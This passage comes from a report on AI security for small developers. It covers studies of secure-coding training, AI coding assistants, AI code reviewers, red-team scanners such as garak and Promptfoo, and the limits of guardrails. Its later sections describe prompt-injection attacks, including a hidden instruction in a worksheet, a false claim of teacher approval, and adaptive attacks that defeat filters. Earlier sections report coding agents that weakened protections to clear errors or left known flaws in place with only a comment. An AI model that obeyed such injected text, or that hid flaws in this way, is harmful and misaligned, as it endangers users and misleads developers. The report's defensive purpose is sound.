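Nazari and colleagues compare the scores of the five finishers with those of all 19 starters, but people who finish an evening course may well have known more at the beginning. Comparing each finisher's scores before and after the course would remove that problem. It would still not show that the workshops caused the improvement, because participants might have remembered the questions or learned about AI security at work in the meantime. To rule this out, the researchers would need a control group, such as applicants randomly assigned to a later session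 and tested at the same times. The claim that both versions taught equally well has even weaker support, because it rests on two people from the first version and five from the second, and the paper gives no starting scores for the first.

Such a design can still show whether a course is practical. An independent evaluator sat in on all six sessions of the second version and found the lectures clear, but saw that some participants could not unzip a file. Two of the five who answered the final survey gave the clarity of the laboratory instructions the lowest possible rating. One complained of unnecessary code in the exercise files and of having to pay for enough computing power to run them. A small developer studying alone would have had no assistant to help with these problems.

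SecureAI is also hard to compare with other courses. *AI Security Literacy* (2026), which proposes a curriculum for schools, notes that no public dataset exists for measuring what people know about AI security, so each programme needs its own test. Even a perfect score would not show whether the learner went on to build a safer product.

### From lessons to secure code

Researchers disagree about whether security training makes code safer. Ryan and colleagues describe a gradual academic consensus that it does not, but they reject that view. They argue that the analysis behind it is too coarse to tell good training from bad, and that it contradicts the lead author's long experience as a developer. But they found no studies of how secure-coding training affects the security of software, so neither side has much evidence.

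Training might fail partly because developers lack motivation. Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 professional developers in North America for *Software security in practice*. They set out to study how developers learn about security, but found that even those with the necessary knowledge might not use it, and that motivation without knowledge was not enough either. They describe three kinds of missing motivation: developers may feel unable to do the work, see it as irrelevant or someone else's job, or actively resist it, for instance because a security tool would disrupt their routine. A course can help with the first and perhaps the second.

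Developers in these firms preferred to learn on the job. A tester who found a flaw would explain it and suggest a fix, or a reviewer would draw the problem on a whiteboard. Assal and colleagues class this as relatively cheap and mandatory training as relatively expensive. For a small developer the costs are reversed, because a course may be free but the team has no experienced colleague to learn from.

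Experiments on password storage show how much it matters whether developers are asked for security. A website should store a password only as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original, so that a thief who copies the database does not get the passwords. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) hired 80 freelancers to finish the part of a website that registers users, and randomly divided them into four groups of 20. Two groups received one extra sentence asking them to store the password securely, and two were told to use an AI tool. The researchers scored the security of each solution from 0 to 7. If a solution stored readable passwords, they returned it and asked the freelancer to make it secure.

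| Extra instruction | Sent back, of 20 | Mean first score | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

(For the last group, the paper's text says that seven had their work sent back, but its list of individual results shows six.)

The freelancers given no extra instruction did badly at first but very well once someone asked for security. Most of them evidently knew how to protect a password or could find out, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the insecure first attempts. Freelancers also overestimated how careful they would have been without being asked. Of the 40 who were asked for security at the start, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway, but three-quarters of those given no extra instruction did not do so at first.

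The experiment ran in the first half of 2024, and coding assistants have improved greatly since, so the scores are a poor guide to the code today's assistants would write. The effect of asking for security is probably more durable. Ryan and colleagues cite password experiments from before AI assistants were widespread, in which a request for security raised the odds of a secure solution by up to 30 times.

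Some participants did lack knowledge. Six of the 41 who got their work back never revised it, mostly because they believed the passwords were already safe. Several had used Base64, a way of rewriting data that anyone can reverse, and took it for encryption. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) describes a related experiment in which freelancers were given an AI assistant rigged to recommend an insecure method. Security prompts, warnings and written guidelines all raised awareness, but a warning works only if the reader understands enough to act on it. Of those warned about the insecure advice, 32% still accepted weak code, mistakenly thinking it was secure.

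*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an earlier laboratory study of 20 students in which those who understood the security concepts did not always produce secure solutions. Training may do more to build the habit of checking code for security. In *Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026), people with more and less security expertise used ChatGPT in broadly similar ways, but those with more expertise checked more often whether their code was secure.

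### Courses or safe defaults

If one sentence can change so much, a safe default might do even better, because it doesn't depend on a client making the request or a developer remembering the lesson. The developers who most need a course may be the least likely to look for one. Many of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted defences built into the programming libraries and cloud services they already used.

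Yardim and colleagues watched 21 students attempt a similar task in which passwords were not hashed by default. ChatGPT advised two of them to use a well-tested hashing library. One had trouble installing it and the other wanted to avoid outside code, so both asked for an alternative, and ChatGPT gave them weaker code. Both had already received the right advice, so more teaching about hashing might not have helped, but a website framework that hashed every password automatically would have.

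Ryan and colleagues object that safer tools may be of little use if nobody encourages developers to use them. They point out that in the password experiments, asking for security had a considerably larger effect than the choice of library. This is a good argument against relying on optional tools, but a default takes effect without encouragement. The ready-made security instructions that OpenSSF (2025) publishes for coding assistants are partly optional and partly automatic. A developer has to know that they exist and add them to a project, but the assistant then receives them without further effort.

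Defaults work best for mistakes that are the same in every product, such as readable passwords and public databases. They help much less with decisions that depend on what a product is for. A database host can keep strangers out by default, but the makers of a homework helper have to decide whether it needs to store pupils' chats at all and, if it does, prevent it from fetching one pupil's chats for another. An hour learning about least privilege and the lethal trifecta would prepare them for this better than a long course on attacking image classifiers.

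## AI coding assistants as teachers and reviewers

A coding assistant can explain least privilege, write the code that enforces it and check the result. For a two-person team, that could stand in for much of the training and staff that a larger company has. So far, it has done so unevenly. Assistants are getting better at security work when someone asks for it, but small developers often don't ask, and the most inexperienced developers are the least able to tell when something is missing.

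### Features first, security on request

Suppose the makers of the homework helper ask their assistant to let pupils change their display names. The assistant writes a form and server code that saves the new name. The pair try it, see the name change and move on. But the server also needs to check that the person sending the request owns the account. The pair didn't ask for this check, so it exists only if the assistant added it anyway. The form looks the same either way, so they would have to read the code or try to change another pupil's name to find out.

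In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern in their own prototypes, where the assistants built what was explicitly requested but overlooked unstated needs such as security. Professionals work this way too. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026, 14 of whom then did a coding task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some built a profile-editing feature much like the one above, while others set up a new project or repaired a file upload that could mix up different users' files.

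None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first request, although they had just discussed it in an interview. (One passage in the paper gives the figure as 12 of the 14.) Two participants caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. One read the code for the profile feature and saw that the server took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained and learned from its answer about attacks that flood a server with traffic, which he had not considered.

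Bappy and colleagues conclude that assistants move security work from writing code to reviewing it, so developers react to faults instead of preventing them. Their sessions are consistent with this but can't show a change, because nobody did the tasks without an assistant. The older password experiments showed that developers neglected security when nobody asked for it, even before assistants were common. Assistants may still make this habit worse, because someone who writes each line has more chances to notice a problem than someone who receives finished code.

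The participants' experience did not predict who noticed the flaws. This is weak evidence, since only two people noticed any and nobody in the study had more than five years' experience.

### Judging the result

If a developer's prompt doesn't ask for security, the developer has to notice afterwards that it is missing. *From Prompting to Verification*, the survey that found similar views of AI code among non-developers, novices and professionals, also asked its 162 respondents in February 2026 how they dealt with flaws. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked generated code before using it. The only respondents who said they never checked it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI for another attempt instead of debugging, and to give up because they could not understand the code.

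These differences were modest, and they disappeared once the researchers accounted for how people worked. In both groups, people who did more coding without AI reported checking more often. Practice coding without AI may therefore matter more than job title, but 46% of the non-developers never did it. These figures are self-reported.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* reports an experiment on whether an AI assistant can make up for inexperience. The researchers divided 159 freelancers into three equal groups, one working without AI, one with the free version of Gemini and one with the paid version, Gemini Advanced. Google launched Gemini Advanced in 2024, so the results describe models well behind today's. The researchers asked everyone to build part of a website where users register, log in and keep a list of links, and told them to pay attention to security. Each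 solution could earn five points, one for storing passwords safely and one for resisting each of four common weaknesses.

| Among working solutions | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average security score, of 5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Unsafe password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Open to cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

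The differences in average score could be due to chance, although the gap between paid Gemini and no AI came close to statistical significance. Gemini users stored passwords safely more often, and their code was less vulnerable to SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed by a visitor as a command. They did no better against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send commands the visitor never intended. Only four participants reported doing anything about that attack. A general instruction to be secure evidently did not lead most developers, or Gemini, to address it.

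More experienced programmers wrote safer code, but the link was weak. The paper gives two figures for the increase in the odds of a higher score, 43% in one place and 23% in another. Prior security experience made no significant difference.

Gemini may have worked as a teacher for some participants. Those without a security background averaged 1.8 points without AI and 2.7 with the paid version, but these were groups of about 20 and the researchers did not test that contrast separately. One freelancer was sure of the wrong way to insert values into a database query until Gemini corrected him. Another found its advice on hashing and checking forms confusing and could not apply it. A third trusted the code because he did not know enough to find fault with it. The researchers did not test anyone's knowledge afterwards, so it is unclear whether participants learned something they could use without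 Gemini.

### Flaws in published applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for traces of two tools, Lovable and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. They kept 9,041 projects in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of the code. Nearly all were web applications, and half went from first to last change in about eight days or less. The researchers then randomly selected 200 of the 984 web applications that were online.

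Two coding agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every application twice with different sets of security instructions. Another agent then ran harmless tests on the live site to check whether an attacker could exploit each suspected flaw. Two of the researchers then had to agree that the flaw was real. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications and rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. In 64% of the applications, someone could see or do something they weren't authorized to.

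Deng and colleagues did not audit comparable applications written by hand, so their figures can't show that AI made these products less safe than they would have been if their makers had worked without it. Many of the makers might not have built anything without AI. The sample also excludes private code, and some of the applications may have had no users.

To explain the flaws, the researchers read the code, its comments and the history of changes, and arrived at eight "failure modes".

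| Failure mode | What happens | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the request never mentioned | 658 |
| Demo-oriented design | The assistant picks a shortcut suited to a demonstration | 174 |
| Incomplete change propagation | The assistant adds a protection in one place and misses others | 110 |
| Function-fix side effects | The assistant clears an error by weakening a protection | 100 |
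| User-dependent security | Safety depends on a step left to the user | 72 |
| Forgotten obligations | A temporary gap stays open after release | 50 |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something that does not exist | 13 |
| Insecure instructions | The user asks for something unsafe and gets it | 9 |

One application's login code let in anyone who supplied a registered email address, with a note to add password checking later. In another project, the agent followed written instructions to disguise an OpenAI API key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each letter along the alphabet, so that the key could go on GitHub.

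The counts are less certain than the flaws. The researchers had no record of most conversations between users and agents, so they had to infer what users had asked for. As they acknowledge, unsafe instructions show up only if someone saved them in the project, so the count of nine is probably far too low. Some of the 658 cases under "hidden security rules" may also be misclassified. Still, the most common problem was a necessary protection that nobody mentioned, which fits the coding sessions that Bappy and colleagues watched.

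### A backup on GitHub

User-dependent security accounts for only 72 of the flaws, but these are the ones a beginner is least likely to spot. Suppose the homework helper's makers worry about losing pupils' chats and ask their assistant for a nightly backup. The assistant writes a script that copies the database into a folder inside the project. The script works, and the copies are private as long as the folder stays on the laptop.

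The pair publish their code with Git, a program that records changes to a project and can send them to GitHub. Experienced developers keep private folders out of Git by listing them in a file called .gitignore. The assistant leaves this step to the pair, who have never heard of the file. The next time they upload their work to a public repository, the pupils' chats go with it. Deleting the folder a week later does not remove the chats from earlier versions stored in Git, and a stranger may already have a copy.

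Deng and colleagues found a real case of this kind, in which a user had published database backups containing names, email addresses and hashed passwords. Any current assistant could explain .gitignore, but the pair have no reason to ask, and a course would help only if it happened to cover the file. The simplest remedy is for the assistant to add the folder to .gitignore when it creates the folder. Deng and colleagues also recommend that agents check for exposed secret files before an application goes online.

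### Better requests and better models

Deng and colleagues also tested what might prevent such flaws. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which from least to most capable are Luna, Terra and Sol. The standard setup gave Terra a short request in a non-expert's words, and each other setup changed one thing. No request named the flaw. They ran each setup 210 times.

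| Change to the standard setup | Runs that repeated the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Request says "ready for production" | 11% |
| Added security instructions for the agent | 12% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 23% |
| Request tells the agent to review its changes | 24% |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 26% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 40% |
| Detailed technical request | 46% |

A few words about production cut the failures by more than half. Similarly, one sentence about security changed the freelancers' work in Yardim and colleagues' experiment. A general instruction to review the changes hardly helped, but the engineer in Bappy and colleagues' study got a useful answer when they asked specifically about security. That is only one case, but it suggests the wording of the question matters.

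The detailed request did worst. Based on the agents' records, Deng and colleagues think technical instructions made the agents follow the specification literally and left them less room to use their own judgement about security. Small developers who paste in an expert-looking prompt they don't understand may therefore get less secure code.

The researchers chose tasks on which an agent had already gone wrong, so the 26% is not a general failure rate for GPT-5.6. Terra avoided the old mistake in about three-quarters of the runs without any special instruction. For user-dependent security, it repeated the flaw in one of 12 runs, though these covered only four cases. Models have improved since the time of Claude 3 and GPT-4o, when the seven tools that *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested were current. Every tool produced some vulnerable code across the study's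 81 Python tasks, but the tasks were ones likely to produce flaws.

The step from Terra to Sol brought no further gain, however, so small developers can't count on the next model to solve the problem. Results also depended partly on luck, since three identical attempts produced a mix of safe and unsafe code in 22% of the combinations of task and setup. In about a fifth of the runs that went wrong, the agent had noted the risk but left the flaw in, often adding a comment or a warning instead of fixing it. A professional might act on such a warning, but someone who only looks at the finished page may never see it.

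### How accurate AI reviewers are

A separate review doesn't depend on the developer's first request, and AI reviewers are now good at finding flaws. Deng and colleagues' four audits together found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in Juice Shop, a practice website. Two outside researchers examined 20 of the 200 applications without seeing the AI's reports and found nothing the audits had missed.

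False alarms were the larger problem. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 suspected flaws and could confirm only 56% of them. The agent that tested each suspected flaw filtered out most of the false alarms, and human reviewers rejected just 8% of what it passed on. A developer whose AI reviewer lacks this testing step must separate real flaws from false ones, which takes security knowledge that many small developers lack. The reviews also used considerable computing resources, averaging about 14 million tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use) and 39 minutes of computing time per application.

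The companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude now reviews and fixes vulnerabilities as you write code* reports that Anthropic saw 30–40% fewer security-related comments on proposed code changes when staff used its free reviewing plugin. The code may have had fewer flaws, or human reviewers may have looked less closely at code they believed an AI had checked. OpenAI reported that its reviewer found serious flaws in widely used software, including PHP and Chromium, and that 14 had received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI launches Codex Security to find, validate, and patch software vulnerabilities*. Experts had worked on these projects for years, so the reviewer can find flaws that people miss, but the number does not show how many it misses.

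Models can now also write machine-checked proofs that software has particular security properties, at a scale that human experts could not match. Such a proof is stronger than any review, but it covers only the property stated in it. For example, a proof that the homework helper's code never crashes would not protect a pupil whose chats are on GitHub.

### Prices and access

Individuals can use several AI reviewers, and the cheapest cost nothing to install. Anthropic offers a security guidance plugin on all plans that examines Claude's work as it writes. Anthropic also provides a command, /security-review, for checks on demand. A third product, the Anthropic plugin called Claude Security, sends a team of agents through a whole project and has other agents verify what they find. These were the terms in late 2026:

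| Reviewer | Who can use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security guidance plugin | Anyone with Claude Code | Simple checks are free; deeper reviews count towards usage |
| /security-review command | Individuals on paid plans or pay-as-you-go accounts | Part of a paid plan or account |
| Claude Security plugin | Anyone with a paid plan, API access or a third-party provider | Counts towards usage |
| Managed Claude Security service | Customers on the Enterprise plan | Enterprise plan |
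| Codex Security, through OpenAI's open-source programme | Selected maintainers | Free |

A full scan has no fixed price, so a small team can't easily budget for one. Anthropic warns that a scan can use a lot of tokens and that the cost grows with project size and scan depth and also depends on the model. *Claude Code Now Red-Teams Your Code Before You Commit* (2026), a Valletta Software blog post from the plugin's first days, advises developers to choose carefully what to scan because of budget and size limits. Two scans of the same code can also find different flaws, so Anthropic recommends scanning regularly.

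The guidance plugin is closer to a safe default because it works automatically once installed, but it has gaps that a beginner would not expect. Its deeper reviews silently skip any folder that is not under Git, and the most thorough one runs only when Claude itself records or uploads the changes. If the homework helper's makers type the Git command themselves to upload their backup folder, that review never runs. The plugin also does not block anything, even when it finds a flaw. Both plugins read source code, not the running service, so neither would detect that a hosting account's settings had left a database open to the public.

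The full-scan plugin can also draft a threat model by reading the code and asking the developer about the system. Anthropic tells users to check the draft, because a wrong statement in it can cause later scans to miss a vulnerability. While working with the plugin, a developer could easily confirm something false, such as that only the developer can reach the database.

Open-source maintainers can get more for free. OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* offers them API credits and six months of ChatGPT Pro, with conditional access to Codex Security for core maintainers. The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro and Codex* reports that OpenAI grants access to Codex Security case by case because of the capabilities of its underlying model, GPT-5.4. When Anthropic first previewed its own scanner, it invited maintainers to apply for faster access at no charge.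 These programmes suit people who maintain software that others depend on, so the developer of a new homework helper is unlikely to qualify.

Companies restrict their strongest security models because attackers could also use them to find flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as able to match or surpass elite human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In April, only selected partners could use it. By December, customers could run scans on Mythos through the managed service, but only with an Enterprise plan. Individuals can scan with Claude Fable, although its safety filters flag some security requests, which Claude Code then normally passes to an Opus model.

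OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme that began in February with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals can verify their identity to use more of the model's security abilities, while the tier for advanced research is by invitation only, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers. In *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, a blogger's account of joining, jakubfras adds that people don't need an enterprise programme to start scanning their own code.

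These restrictions probably don't hinder small developers much for now. Deng and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in ordinary coding tools to find the 1,186 flaws, and most were simple omissions, such as a missing check on who was making a request. The homework helper's makers could find many of their own mistakes with a model they already pay for, if they know to run the scan.

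## Testing and filtering tools for language-model applications

A code reviewer such as Claude Security can find a missing login check, but it can't show what a language model will do when it reads a command in a worksheet to ignore its instructions. Threat-modelling aids, red-team scanners and guardrails help with that problem.

Small developers can get all three for little or no money, but they need some security knowledge to choose the right test and interpret the result. Guardrails fail often enough against persistent attackers that a small team should first limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

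| | Threat-modelling aid | Red-team scanner | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A description of the system | A running application and many attack prompts | Each message, or each action the model requests |
| Process | A method or a language model works through possible threats | The scanner sends the prompts and judges the answers | A classifier or a fixed rule looks for something forbidden |
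| Output | A list of threats and remedies | A failure rate for each kind of attack | Permission, a block or a request for human approval |
| Typical failure | A vague description produces vague advice | The judge misreads an answer, or no prompt covers the flaw | An attack gets through, or the filter blocks a harmless request |

### Threat modelling with MAESTRO

MAESTRO is a threat-modelling method for AI agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides a system into seven layers, which include the language model, the data, the agent's framework and the computers that run it. Developers look for threats within each layer, then for threats that spread between layers. In the homework helper, an instruction hidden in a worksheet would enter through the data layer and then, in the agent layer, lead the model to request a pupil's chats.

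A companion program, the MAESTRO Threat Analyzer, does part of this work. The developer describes the system's architecture, and a language model lists threats for each layer and suggests remedies.

Krog and colleagues at the Alexandra Institute, a Danish research organisation, tried both MAESTRO and the Threat Analyzer in their workshops with two startups. Hipako's developer, who had done threat modelling before, found MAESTRO straightforward. The developer quickly ruled out the layers that didn't apply to Hipako's product and learned of AI-specific threats the company had not considered. The other startup had no security expertise and at first found the method complex. Going through the layers one at a time still helped the team see which parts of its system mattered, and the Threat Analyzer gave the team a place to start. Krog and colleagues advise starting with the most relevant layers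 and adding others with experience.

The workshops show that a team without security training can complete the exercise with help from researchers. It is less clear whether the team could do so alone, and nobody checked the resulting lists of threats against an expert's. Hipako's developer noticed that the program gave generic answers when the description lacked detail. A beginner is more likely to leave out detail and less likely to notice that the answers are generic.

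### Testing Hipako with garak

Developers can then test whether a suspected weakness is real with garak, a free command-line scanner. It has more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts designed to cause a particular failure, such as leaking data or following an injected instruction. Programs called detectors check the answers, and garak reports how many failed.

A developer can use garak to test a bare model or a finished application. For an application, the developer writes a short configuration file that gives the application's web address, how to send it a prompt and where to find the answer. The file usually needs login details too.

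Hipako already suspected the image leak in its chat display, and Krog and colleagues confirmed it with garak's probes for this type of attack. The change to the display code then closed the leak. The scanner was useful partly because the team knew which probes to run. A beginner who ran every probe would have had to recognise this result among many others.

garak's results also need careful reading. The tool marks a test as "FAIL" if even one answer was bad, so a developer has to check the rate beside the word to distinguish one bad answer out of 840 from several hundred. garak's developers say the scores have no scientific validity and users cannot meaningfully compare one probe's score with another's.

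The detectors also make mistakes. Some look for keywords and others use a classifier. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* grades them by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses failures or raises false alarms. Scores above 0.8 are rated "excellent", and scores of 0.2 or below are rated "critical". garak also condenses results into a grade from 1 to 5. According to its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, it grades each result on both its pass rate and a statistical comparison score, keeps the lower grade, and then averages across the more important probes. This average can hide a failure that matters to a particular product. The most useful output for a small team is probably the "hit log", which lists the attempts that succeeded, because developers can read those answers and judge whether they would cause harm.

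### Attacks written for one application

Promptfoo, another open-source scanner, uses a language model to write attacks tailored to the developer's description of the application's purpose. A language model usually grades the application's answers as well. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, a scan takes three commands, which create the configuration, run the attacks and open the report.

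Several of Promptfoo's ready-made tests fit the homework helper closely. Some check whether information leaks between users' sessions and whether one user can fetch another's records. Others cover COPPA and FERPA, American laws on the privacy of children and students. By default, Promptfoo writes five tests for each category, then uses common attack techniques to produce variants of them.

The AI grader can misjudge an answer, for instance by failing a history lesson because it mentions explosives. Developers can correct the grader with written guidance and examples of acceptable answers, but they first have to notice the mistake. Krog and colleagues found Promptfoo slightly harder to set up than garak and suggest starting with garak to see whether this kind of testing helps.

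Using Promptfoo also involves sharing data with the company. Its *Data Handling and Privacy* page explains that Promptfoo's servers write and grade the tests unless developers supply an OpenAI API key, sign in with a ChatGPT account or configure another model. When the servers do this work, they receive the product description, the test prompts and the application's answers. Some tests run only through those servers, including the two kinds the homework helper needs most, which check for indirect prompt injection and unauthorised access to data. The helper's makers should therefore scan a copy that contains invented pupils. Developers need a paid plan to run every test in complete isolation from Promptfoo's servers.

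### Licences, owners and free limits

| Tool | Owner and licence | Set-up | Running cost | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO Threat Analyzer | Cloud Security Alliance; public code on GitHub | Install it and describe the system | Calls to a language model, with no usage fee if the model runs on the developer's computer | Enough to spot missing or irrelevant threats |
| garak | NVIDIA; Apache 2.0 | Install a Python package and write a connection file | The application's own model calls | Enough to choose probes and check the failures |
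| Promptfoo | OpenAI, which announced the purchase in March 2026; open source with hosted services | Install it, connect the application and describe its purpose | The application's model calls; the free plan allows 10,000 test requests a month | Enough to correct the AI grader |
| Guardrails | Varies; Meta offers Prompt Guard as a download and Google offers Model Armor as a cloud service | Route every message or action through the check | Extra computing for every message | Enough to balance missed attacks against false alarms |

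There is no sign so far that the takeover has reduced what Promptfoo offers for free. When OpenAI (2026) announced the purchase, it said it would keep building the open-source project while adding Promptfoo's technology to Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists a free plan with 10,000 test requests a month. A developer who goes over the limit cannot start another scan until the following month, according to Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits*.

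Promptfoo's free plan omits suggested steps for fixing each problem, which beginners would value. Promptfoo lists these as an enterprise feature, and enterprise customers have to ask for a price. OpenAI could also change the hosted services at any time. NVIDIA has less control over garak because its Apache licence lets people keep using, changing and sharing code they have already downloaded.

### The cost of a scan

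A free scanner still makes the developer's application call a paid language model. The basic cost is:

cost = probes × prompts per probe × repetitions × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

A default garak run sends 80,000 requests or more, according to the tool's documentation. It runs every active probe, aims for at most 256 prompts per probe and repeats each prompt five times. Running all 190 probes at those limits would take about 243,000 requests, but some probes are inactive by default and many have fewer than 256 prompts.

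Suppose each request to the homework helper uses 1,000 input tokens, because the pair's instructions and the textbook passages are sent with the attack, and 300 output tokens for the answer. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, each request costs a quarter of a cent.

| Scan | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Default garak run | 80,000 | $200 |
| The same run with two repetitions instead of five | 32,000 | $80 |
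| Promptfoo's free monthly allowance | 10,000 | $25 |
| One garak probe with 256 prompts | 1,280 | $3.20 |

The default run would cost $1,000 with a model five times as expensive. These amounts exclude the cost of any model that writes attacks or judges answers on the developer's account. Abhiraj-GetGarak described similar costs in *Feature Request*, a post on garak's GitHub page, complaining that a scan of a commercial model can cost hundreds of dollars and that garak had no way to cap spending. A beginner who accepts the defaults could therefore get a large bill, even though a developer who knows which probe to run might spend a few dollars or less.

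Time can be a bigger obstacle. If each answer takes five seconds, 80,000 requests sent one after another take more than four and a half days. garak can send 32 requests at once, which would cut the time to about three and a half hours if the API platform allowed it, but parallel sending is off by default.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

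Published tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus models provide data for checking this formula. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which covers a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of an agent that operates a graphical interface. The figures used here are for that agent without added safeguards.

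| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is fairly close at ten tries but far too high after that, probably because each reported rate is an average over many test scenarios, some much harder to break than others. Once early tries have broken the easy scenarios, later tries mostly fail on the hard ones.

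Suppose that attacks had a 7.5% chance of succeeding on each try in 63% of the scenarios and never succeeded in the other 37%. The average success rate would be 4.7% after one try, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly the reported figures for Opus 4.5. The real scenarios surely don't fall into two such distinct groups, but unequal difficulty alone could explain the gap.

This is not very reassuring for an individual developer. If the homework helper resembled one of the weak scenarios, at least one of 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure could have a better chance of success than the formula predicts. Each pupil who uploads a worksheet the attacker has poisoned also counts as another attempt.

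Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks in a general Gray Swan test succeeded within 15 tries 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, released in July 2026, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The article gives no single-try rate for this test, but if every scenario were equally hard, the formula would give about one success in 740 single tries and a success rate of about 13% after 100 tries. If a few weak scenarios accounted for all the successes, the rate after 100 tries could stay near 2%. The actual rate after 100 tries is probably between 2% and 13%, unless attackers learn from earlier tries.

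OpenAI's results vary more with the type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while indirect attacks worked 3.77% of the time on average. Luna, the least capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, had the lowest indirect rate, at 2.94%, so paying for a stronger model doesn't necessarily give more protection. For indirect attacks on Sol, the formula gives a 32% chance of at least one success in ten tries, which is probably somewhat too high for the same reason as before.

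A developer can't assume that a model's published attack success rate applies to their application. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it operated a graphical interface. Attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios, but those tests used Anthropic's own software. The homework helper has different instructions, tools and data, so its makers would still have to test it.

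By the same arithmetic, a scan can easily miss a flaw. If a particular prompt works on 4.7% of tries, garak's five repetitions have a 21% chance of catching it, and two repetitions have a 9% chance. A full probe does better because it sends many different prompts. Still, the pair should not treat a clean result as proof of safety, especially after cutting repetitions to save money.

### Guardrails against persistent attackers

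The simplest guardrails try to recognise hostile text. A filter might check each worksheet before the language model reads it, or each answer before a pupil sees it. Such filters can stop clumsy attacks and some harmful answers, which makes them worth having in a product for children. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, safeguards lowered the success rate of single attacks from 7.03% to 2.09%. Safeguards helped less against repeated attempts, lowering the success rate from 78.6% to 57.1% in the 200-try test of Opus 4.6.

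Attackers who know the defence can succeed far more often. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and human attackers reached 100%. Few people will put that much effort into attacking a homework helper, so its real failure rate may be much lower. But the original tests used a fixed list of attacks and were evidently a poor guide to how the filters would cope with someone trying to beat them.

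Some attacks look like ordinary messages. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested two versions of the Prompt Guard filter on 4,200 pairs of emails to an AI assistant. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, where one falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to act and the other made an ordinary request. The filters could barely tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

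This test was hard for Prompt Guard because it looks for suspicious wording and the emails contained none. The filter also received only the email, not the user's request, so it could not check the claim. A worksheet could similarly include a claim that the teacher had approved sharing a pupil's earlier answers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking cases in which the claim is true. In their tests, an automated attacker that kept revising the false context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

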